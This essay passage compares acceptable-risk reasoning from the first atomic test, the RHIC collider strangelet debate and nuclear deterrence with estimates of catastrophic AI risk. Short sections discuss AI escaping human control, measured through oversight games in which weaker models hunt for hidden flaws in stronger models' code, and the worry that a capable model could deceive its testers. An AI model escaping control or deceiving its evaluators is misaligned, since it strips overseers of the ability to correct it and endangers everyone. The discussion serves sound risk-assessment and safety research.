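Writers on AI often omit the limit and repeat the estimate with a different value. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the estimate as less than 3×10⁻⁵, ten times Buck's figure. The Guardian's article about that paper, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), gives it as "slightly less" than one in three million. The Ukrainian site dev.ua then repeated the Guardian's version as a probability that Compton had calculated.

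| Version | Probability | Expected deaths in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Buck: three in a million | 0.000003 | 6,900 |
| Engels and colleagues: 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.00003 | 69,000 |
| The Guardian and dev.ua: one in three million | 0.00000033 | 770 |

The highest version of Compton's limit is 90 times the lowest. That difference would matter a great deal to a regulator who wanted to adopt the limit, but it matters much less in an argument about whether AI is too dangerous, because Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over 33,000 times Buck's figure and over 3,000 times the highest version. If the physicists had estimated a risk anywhere near 10%, they would have had to end the project under Compton's rule, so the decision to go ahead in 1945 is not a precedent for accepting a risk of that size.

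### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues, including the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark told The Guardian that he had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants AI companies to calculate their own figures and thinks agreement among them would create the political will for international safety rules.

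The 90% appears to come from games in which a weaker language model supervises a stronger one, for instance by looking for a hidden flaw in its code. Engels and colleagues estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead on Elo, the chess rating system, where such a lead makes a player a ten-to-one favourite. Their estimates ranged from 9.4% in the hardest game to 51.7% in the easiest, so the chance of failure was between about 48% and 91%.

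The headline figure therefore depends on the choice of game, the size of the gap, and the assumption that a model's success in a simple game helps predict its ability to escape in the real world. The researchers say their method would need more realistic tests before it could estimate the Compton constant.

The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition before the first atomic test identified the most dangerous reaction, overstated how strong it could be, and showed that it would still die out. They did not calculate a percentage chance of ignition. An AI company that followed their example would have to show that its system could not escape even under assumptions that favoured escape, which is much harder than producing a percentage.

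### The dispute over "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. He warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Zhao wrote that the project's scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway.

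His comment drew the objection that the physicists had feared nitrogen in the atmosphere might burn, but had satisfied themselves before the test that it would not. On this account, they were not risking the world to stay ahead of a rival.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, had already defended a view closer to Zhao's. He accepts that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but says the people in charge did not know this. He points to the call for further work at the end of the 1946 report and compares it with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, said further research was needed, and released it.

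Häggström's account implies that the 1946 report came before the 1945 test, which weakens the parallel. His claim is still true in a limited sense, because the physicists had a strong argument but no guarantee that it was complete. Zhao needs an example of people accepting a large risk under pressure, but the physicists thought this risk was negligible. The arms race supports Zhao's warning better. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, yet Germany never had a serious bomb programme, and work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By one account, Germany decided against a crash programme partly because its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere.

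### Differences between the bomb and AI

The physicists knew which quantities to compare, and they understood the repulsion between nuclei very well. AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating extinction risk. They also have no theory of intelligence as solid as nuclear physics. But they can study weaker systems before building stronger ones, whereas nobody could safely ignite a small part of the atmosphere. Häggström argues, however, that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release, and that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers.

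Secrecy is another difference. A small number of scientists and officials assessed the ignition risk, and the public knew nothing about it during the war. One scientist complained to an interviewer that the question had got into a document that went to Washington, where someone would notice it every so often and ask about it again. Bethe's Senate testimony made the subject public, but only after the test. The argument about AI is already public, which gives people a chance to object before the most dangerous systems exist, but doesn't mean they have agreed to the risk. Häggström rejects giving each individual a veto, because that would stop almost any large project, and calls instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue.

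The war also increased the possible benefit of taking a given risk. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people in about six years, or more than 27,000 a day. Ending it a few hours sooner could therefore have saved 7,000 lives, which is the number of expected deaths that Compton's limit allowed, counting only people alive at the time. AI's benefits may not be as urgent, so a peacetime developer cannot simply adopt a wartime limit.

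The physics was the same in every explosion, so once one bomb had failed to ignite the air, similar bombs were very unlikely to do so, and the risk did not build up with each test. But each new AI system may be more capable than the last, so a safe release is weaker evidence about the next one than a safe bomb test was. Engels and colleagues model this as a series of occasions on which humans could permanently lose control, each with the same probability p. The chance of still being in control after n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is three in a million, loss of control becomes more likely than not after about 231,000 occasions. If p is 2%, it takes 35 occasions, and if p is 10%, it takes seven.

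The risk from AI could fall if a safety method kept working, or rise if systems became too capable for their supervisors to oversee. Either way, Compton set his limit for a single project, so anyone who uses it for AI has to say whether it covers each release or all of AI development.

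## Particle colliders and the demand for far smaller limits

In 1999, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Journalists asked whether it could destroy the Earth. Two groups of physicists calculated upper bounds on the risk and judged them low enough. Kent, who also criticised the asteroid test, disagreed. He worked out acceptable risk limits of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²² a year. Even the looser limit is billions of times stricter than the three in a million that Compton reportedly accepted.

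### How a collider might destroy the Earth

Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists have suggested that matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. Physicists call a small lump of this matter a strangelet, and nobody has observed one.

The scare began with a letter in *Scientific American* about whether RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but raised the possibility of strangelets and compared them to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, questions about RHIC's safety spread through the media anyway, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report.

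Only a negatively charged strangelet would be dangerous. Nuclei are positively charged, so it would attract one and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how the strangelet could sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

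In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) argued that strange matter could cause a disaster only if four conditions held. It would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, their most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make such a lump. The panel thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect either of the last two.

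### Bounds from the Moon and from exploding stars

Both groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which include fast-moving heavy nuclei, have been colliding with each other and with moons and planets for billions of years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, some of the damage should be visible.

The Moon has no atmosphere to protect its surface, which is rich in iron. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon about 2×10²² times at RHIC's energy. They assumed that only about one in a million of any strangelets produced would come to rest without breaking up, which leaves the equivalent of 2×10¹⁶ collisions. Since the Moon still exists, the chance of a dangerous strangelet is probably no more than about 1 in 2×10¹⁶ per collision. RHIC's planners expected 2×10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the total risk is at most about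 2×10¹¹ ÷ 2×10¹⁶, or 10⁻⁵.

Dar and colleagues noticed a gap in the safety argument based on the Moon's survival. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet produced might leave at nearly the speed of light and break apart. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. The closest natural equivalent is a head-on collision between two cosmic rays in open space. Strangelets from these collisions would drift until they became part of a new star, and would eventually destroy it in something like a supernova.

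If p is the chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. A typical galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5×10¹⁶ × p stars a year, averaged over ten billion years. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years and would have noticed an extra 0.0025 a year, half as many again. So p is below 10⁻¹⁹, and 2×10¹¹ collisions carry a total risk below 2×10⁻⁸.

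The table gives the bounds for ten years of running and the most expected deaths each allows in a world of six billion people.

| Evidence | Assumption | Upper bound | Expected deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron collisions at lower energies are as dangerous as RHIC's | 2×10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon | Very heavy nuclei such as gold are necessary, but lower energies suffice | 2×10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
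| Moon | Iron suffices, but only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon | Both very heavy nuclei and RHIC's energy are necessary | None | No limit |
| Supernovae | A strangelet destroys the Earth quickly | 2×10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae | A strangelet takes up to a billion years | 2×10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

The supernova bound also doesn't rule out danger from short-lived strangelets. A strangelet that lasted a second would have time to start a disaster on Earth, but in space it would decay long before it reached a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that every such bound relies on some theory, so nobody should trust the bound more than that theory.

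### The "comfortable margin of error"

In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel gave weaker bounds on the risk for two of the Moon cases, about 10⁻⁴ and 2×10⁻⁵, and said they left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The panel withdrew the phrase, tightened its bounds tenfold, and declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable. It now relied on theory and admitted that, under worst-case assumptions, observation alone gives no fully satisfactory limit.

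In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at the cause of the mistake. If RHIC were certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the risk from RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

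Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound, 2×10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the panel's original report. He knew of no attempt to obtain a new authorisation after the revision, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old version.

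### Kent's limits, step by step

Kent multiplied the supernova bound of 2×10⁻⁸ by a world population of 6×10⁹ to get 120 expected deaths. The bound is about as small as an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, but Kent doubts that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He guesses that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths. People are usually risk-averse, so he considers a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives.

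He then looked for an existing policy to compare. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to be below 10⁻⁵ a year, and it wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below 10⁻⁶. It also set a separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent used five:

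- 10⁻⁶ a year × 5 deaths = 5×10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
- 5×10⁻⁶ ÷ 6×10⁹ people ≈ 8×10⁻¹⁶, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

This counts only people alive now. To include future people, Kent supposed that the Earth could support ten billion people for another billion years, with each person living for a century:

- 10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁷ lives.
- 10¹⁷ is ten million times today's population, in round figures, so the limit falls to 10⁻¹⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁻²² a year.

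Kent says an acceptable risk should be well below these figures. The last step has some support from the Board's policy that future people should get at least as much protection as people alive today. Someone who holds a person-affecting view would stop at 10⁻¹⁵.

The scaling from five people to six billion is easier to question. The Board's main limits apply to the risk faced by the people most exposed to a site, and a limit on each person's risk need not become stricter as more people face that risk. Read this way, the limits would allow a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. I think few regulators would accept this, but they would need a principle beyond the Board's main limits to reject it.

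### Replies to Kent

The physicists had offered their risk bound as reassurance, but Kent multiplied it by the world population and found that it allows up to 120 expected deaths. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, called that multiplication "absurd". He would have a point if Kent had presented 120 deaths as a forecast, but the figure is an upper limit, and the true risk may well be zero, as Kent says himself.

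Another objection is that Kent considers the experiment's possible harms but not its benefits. He partly accepts this. RHIC advanced basic science, and it might have led to a discovery that saved many lives, though it might also have led to one that killed many people. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ could therefore be too strict. But the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible, and a large benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible.

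Critics also said that such strict limits would bring ordinary life to a halt. Kent replies that nobody has shown this, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of smaller experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk. If a consistent policy proved impossible, he would reconsider it. Toby Ord and two colleagues address an extreme version of the objection, in which we couldn't even drop a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Since there is no plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

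### A bound that allows for survivorship bias

Arguments from the Earth's survival can suffer from survivorship bias. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid this bias in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* For strangelets and black holes, they pointed to other planets and very old stars, which have not collapsed. This evidence does not help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and kill observers as soon as it reached them.

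Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit the risk of vacuum decay. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen to a given planet less than once in a billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven report's finding that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to cause one, which gives a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

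In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent replied that a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so the planet's formation date cannot be used to infer how common dangerous strangelets are. This objection has less force against vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet formed there. Kent also argued that the factor of 1,000 could be as low as ten on cautious assumptions, and that even 10⁻¹², which is 1,000 times his own limit, was too high.

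RHIC finished its last run in February 2026 after 25 years and more than 300 trillion collisions, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026). Even without survivorship bias, applying the tenth-likelihood test used for natural extinction to those 25 years would exclude only risks above about 9% a year.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

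A calculated risk is reliable only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about 1,000 times the reported one.

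These chances of error are plausible. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues also cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers knew that the stakes were high, but they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

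The formula also makes it hard to show that a risk meets Kent's limit. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, showing that the risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ would require the chance of catastrophe, given a flaw, to be below 10⁻¹², a number hardly anyone could defend. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk cited by *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), put the risk of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of an error in the argument is far larger than that.

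Combining independent arguments makes a safety case more reliable. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and a colleague had used this approach in their collider safety study. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate, that any remaining ones should keep an electric charge, and that neutral ones able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Kent warns, however, that the theoretical arguments and observational bounds for RHIC were not fully independent, because the bounds also relied on theory.

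### Applying the collider limits to AI

Cosmic rays had caused collisions similar to RHIC's many times before anyone built the machine, but no natural process has provided a comparable test of advanced AI. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds do not generally cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology. Their list of natural catastrophes includes a hostile race of robots arriving from space, but the rarity of such attacks would not show that a system built on Earth is safe.

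The limits are easier to apply to AI than the bounds, because they depend on how many people could die, not on the cause. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is at least five million times the supernova bound, which also covers ten years. Spread evenly over the decade, it is about ten trillion times Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by AI Impacts, wrote that he might accept a risk as high as 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. That is a million times the bound Kent thought too high for RHIC. Kent's limits may be too strict for AI, because its potential benefits are much larger than RHIC's, but anyone who relies on those benefits is no longer claiming that the risk is negligible.

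The objection that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything is weaker for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The formula for flawed arguments also matters less when the estimate is already high, because a mistake in the reasoning behind a 10% estimate could mean that the true risk is higher or lower. The formula matters a great deal when a developer claims a very low risk. If a company calculates a one-in-a-billion risk for a new system, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the risk is about 1 in 10,000.

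Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, with input from experts who had no stake in it. He also recommended that one team make the case for safety and another attack it. An AI company could follow both recommendations without accepting 10⁻¹⁵ as its limit. It would also have to repeat the assessment as use of the system grew. For example, RHIC produced 300 trillion collisions. Some involved particles lighter than gold, but if even a tenth were between gold nuclei, the supernova bound for the whole programme would rise from 2×10⁻⁸ to 3×10⁻⁶, which is Compton's limit.

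## Nuclear war risk during and after the Cold War

For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons ready to devastate the other. Both relied on deterrence, the expectation that neither would attack because the other would retaliate. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman estimates that deterrence has about a 1% chance of failing each year. If he is right, societies have tolerated a very large risk of catastrophe for the sake of security, and a supporter of rapid AI development could argue that they should do so again. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is similar per year (more than 10% within ten years, or just over 1% a year), but it is for the death of everyone rather than a major nuclear war.

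### Kennedy's odds in 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed "somewhere between one out of three and even". *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) traces the remark to Sorensen's 1965 biography and notes that Kennedy did not specify nuclear war. Later writers often add the word "nuclear", and the Harvard Gazette (2007) credited the odds to historians. Scouras thinks a conventional war would probably have turned nuclear, so the added word may matter little.

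Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote 26 years after the Cuban missile crisis that the risk of nuclear war had been as large as 1 in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara remembered thinking he might not live out the week.

None of them knew about some of the worst dangers. Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, which Americans learned only in 1992. American destroyers also dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain reportedly ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before another officer talked him down, an account that became public in 2002. These incidents suggest that Bundy was too optimistic, but they don't provide a better estimate. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that the submarine would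 have fired, because one of the two officers wanted to, but one argument is not enough to establish a frequency.

### How Hellman reached 1% a year

Hellman's first estimate, from 2008, covered only crises over Cuba. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he considered three events that could have started one: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in about fifty years is 6% a year. He gave each a 33% chance of becoming a major crisis, and each major crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon:

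- 6% × 33% ≈ 2% a year for a major crisis.
- 2% × 10% to 50% = 0.2% to 1% a year for the use of at least one weapon.

Hellman estimated the risk of a full-scale war by the same route at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The two ranges are consistent if first use has a 10% to 50% chance of escalating to full-scale war.

His later estimate of 1% a year covers every route to nuclear war and is cruder. He argues that 10% a year is too high, because the world has survived 66 years of deterrence, counting from 1955. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because a thousand years of current policy would produce roughly fifteen crises like the one in 1962, and at least one would probably end in nuclear war. On a logarithmic scale, 1% is midway between these bounds, and he treats anything from a third of a percent to 3% as consistent with it.

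The lower bound depends on whether Kennedy's or Bundy's estimate of the risk per crisis is right. Fifteen crises would almost certainly produce a nuclear war at Kennedy's lower odds of one in three, but would have a 14% chance of doing so at Bundy's 1 in 100. If there is one such crisis every 66 years, the risk is about 0.5% a year on Kennedy's lower odds and 0.015% on Bundy's. On Bundy's odds, the annual risk would therefore be near 1% only if there were some other source of danger.

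### A model of false alarms

A false alarm could start a nuclear war. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated how often American or Russian leaders might launch missiles because they wrongly believed they were under attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. Operators first check a warning signal. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm it, or if nobody can explain it in time during a crisis, the alarm may reach the president, who has minutes to decide whether to launch.

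The researchers had data on the early steps. Between 1977 and 1983, the American system produced 43 to 255 low-level alarms a year and no more than two serious ones a year. No alarm had led to a launch, so they began by treating every probability of launch as equally likely, then updated on the alarms that had passed without one. After n such alarms, this method gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2) for the chance that the next alarm leads to a launch. Ten harmless alarms would still leave a chance of about 8%, so a short record pushes the estimate up.

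Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was 0.9% a year and their mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The median falls to 0.3% if leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rates partly from Hellman, so the 0.9% is not independent support for his estimate. They also left out deliberate war, and they advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

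### Asking experts

Recent surveys give lower figures. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median answer was 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the superforecasters' was 1%, or about 0.05% a year. The median in a sample of the American public was 10%.

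Expert estimates vary enormously around such medians. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the next ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100%, with a median of 20%, and no attack occurred. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes workshops in which 36 experts estimated how imaginary crises would escalate. For one crisis with China, their estimates of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis recurred every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out war after eleven seconds, and another's after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

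Insiders may also be too confident in their probability estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that national security officials were significantly more overconfident than participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament.

### From one weapon to extinction

At a constant hazard of 1% a year, the cumulative risk over forty years is 1 − exp(−0.01 × 40), or 33%. The table applies this conversion to estimates for increasingly severe events. It includes estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants forecast nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction separately, and Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century is 1 in 1,000.

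| Event | Source | Per year | Over forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one weapon used, after a crisis over Cuba | Hellman's 2008 estimate | 0.2% to 1% | 8% to 33% |
| US–Russian war after a false alarm | Barrett and colleagues, median | 0.9% | 30% |
| Major nuclear war by any route | Hellman's later estimate | 1% | 33% |
| At least 10 million deaths | Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.25% | 10% |
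| At least 10 million deaths | Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 0.05% | 2% |
| At least a tenth of humanity killed | 2022 tournament, experts | 0.11% | 4% |
| At least a tenth of humanity killed | 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.05% | 2% |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord | 0.001% | 0.04% |

Different people made these estimates, so comparisons between them are rough. For example, the superforecasters gave almost the same yearly risk for 10 million deaths as for 800 million, although the larger disaster must be less likely.

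In about two-thirds of cases, participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshops thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop at an adversary's use of nuclear weapons in its own region and least likely to escalate to strikes on a US state. Their definition of use included a demonstration blast that killed nobody.

A full-scale war would threaten people far from the explosions mainly through nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress ordered, a National Academies committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people would respond. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as divided. The committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according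 to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

The committee did not estimate a death toll. A blog post about the study, energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, cites other researchers' estimates of one to five billion deaths. Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term effects would depend heavily on whether farmers and governments could adapt the food supply.

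Extinction is therefore much less likely than nuclear war, and Hubinger's estimate for AI is about a thousand times Ord's for nuclear war. The gap can be far smaller when measured in expected deaths. A 1% yearly chance of a war that killed five billion people means 50 million expected deaths a year, compared with about 85 million at Hubinger's figure. If the war killed 100 million, the toll the Harvard Gazette gives for a war in 1962, the expected deaths fall to one million a year. Scouras rejects multiplying probability by harm for nuclear war, because a likely small attack and an unlikely vast one can give the same result but call for different policies. Nuclear risk comes close to Hubinger's figure only if one accepts Hellman's rate, expects a severe nuclear winter, and gives no extra weight to extinction.

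### Whether people accepted the risk

People knew in general terms that they were in danger. Kennedy's broadcast of 22 October 1962 terrified Americans for six days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*. But Kennedy had kept the crisis secret for its first week, and governments concealed some of the gravest incidents for decades. Nobody could tell the public the yearly odds of nuclear war either. Hellman searched for earlier studies that estimated the failure rate of deterrence and found none. RAND later observed that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

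Some officials decided in private how much risk was acceptable, without asking the people who would bear it. *Hellman analysis of 1957 Army report on acceptable risk* quotes an Army report on accidents with nuclear weapons. The report describes a study in which officials counted major American catastrophes over fifty years and reasoned that, because the nation had survived those, it could also survive weapon accidents at a similar rate. It also warned that public reaction to an accident could hamper weapons programmes.

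Many people objected to the risk of nuclear war when they had the chance. About a million demonstrated in New York in June 1982, during a campaign to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. That November, voters in eight of nine states approved freeze proposals. But President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election. His victory shows that fear of nuclear war did not decide how people voted, but not that they accepted the risk. Elections combine many issues, and Reagan presented his own plan for missile defences as a way to reduce the danger.

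Governments also tried to lower the risk. Scouras says fear of nuclear war was the main motive for arms control, including the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the treaties limiting missiles. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so its supporters are mostly countries that are exposed to the risk but don't control the weapons.

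Recent American policy also suggests that governments do not treat such risks as acceptable. The United States was reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons partly because it feared Russian nuclear use. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that even a rise in the probability from 5% to 15% was extremely serious. American leaders gave up some military advantage to avoid a risk with roughly the same probability as the one Hubinger attributes to AI, even though the harm they feared was much smaller than extinction.

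On the other hand, governments have not used some cheap ways to reduce the danger. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, keeping each side's missile submarines far from the other's coasts would cut the median risk of war by false alarm from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time to check a warning. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought six practical policies would together halve the risk of catastrophe. But they gave a secure crisis communications network, one of the two most popular policies, only a 15% chance of adoption. This is fairly good evidence that governments tolerate avoidable nuclear risk, although rivals may fail to agree on a measure that both would prefer. It is weak evidence that the public consents to the risk.

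### Deterrence as the lesser danger

Supporters of deterrence say it prevented something worse, either another world war or Soviet domination. That would make it a risk-risk tradeoff. Suppose deterrence prevented one war as deadly as the Second World War every fifty years. At 60 million deaths per war, it would save an average of 1.2 million lives a year. A 1% yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people would cause an average of one million deaths a year, so deterrence would save slightly more lives than it took. If nuclear winter raised the toll to five billion, deterrence would take about forty times as many lives as it saved.

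Nobody knows how many wars deterrence prevented, and there were always options besides keeping the existing arsenals or surrendering. Sorensen wrote that Kennedy wanted more options than "red or dead", according to the JFK Library's *13 Days*. Deterrence also depends on some nuclear danger, because an attacker has to fear escalation. By contrast, the chance that an AI system escapes control does not help it cure diseases or do other useful work, so its developers can reduce that chance without losing those benefits, except where safety measures delay or limit the system.

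Survival does not show that the risk was worth taking, either. The chance of getting through Hellman's 66 years without a nuclear war is 52% at a risk of 1% a year and 94% at 0.1%, so survival favours the lower rate by less than two to one. The test used for natural extinction, which excludes rates that would make survival less than 10% likely, excludes only rates above about 3.5% a year.

Hellman compares this record with that of the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a burst tyre punctured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's failures had punctured a fuel tank. Near misses can reveal a danger even when no disaster has occurred, although analysts still have to judge how close each one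 came.

### The nuclear precedent in arguments about AI

Both sides of the debate over an AI race draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must reach superintelligence before China and would need a government project like the Manhattan Project. He took the dangers of AI seriously but thought losing the race would be dangerous too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed such a project because rivals might sabotage it. They proposed a form of deterrence in which each country holds back for fear that others would disable its AI systems.

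Others cite nuclear war as a danger to reduce, not as a risk that people have agreed to bear. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war and called for making such risks a global priority. Hellman also considers the nuclear risk too high. He would accept a failure rate for deterrence of 1 in 100 million a year, the same as Russell's limit for AI, but he estimates that the actual rate is a million times higher.

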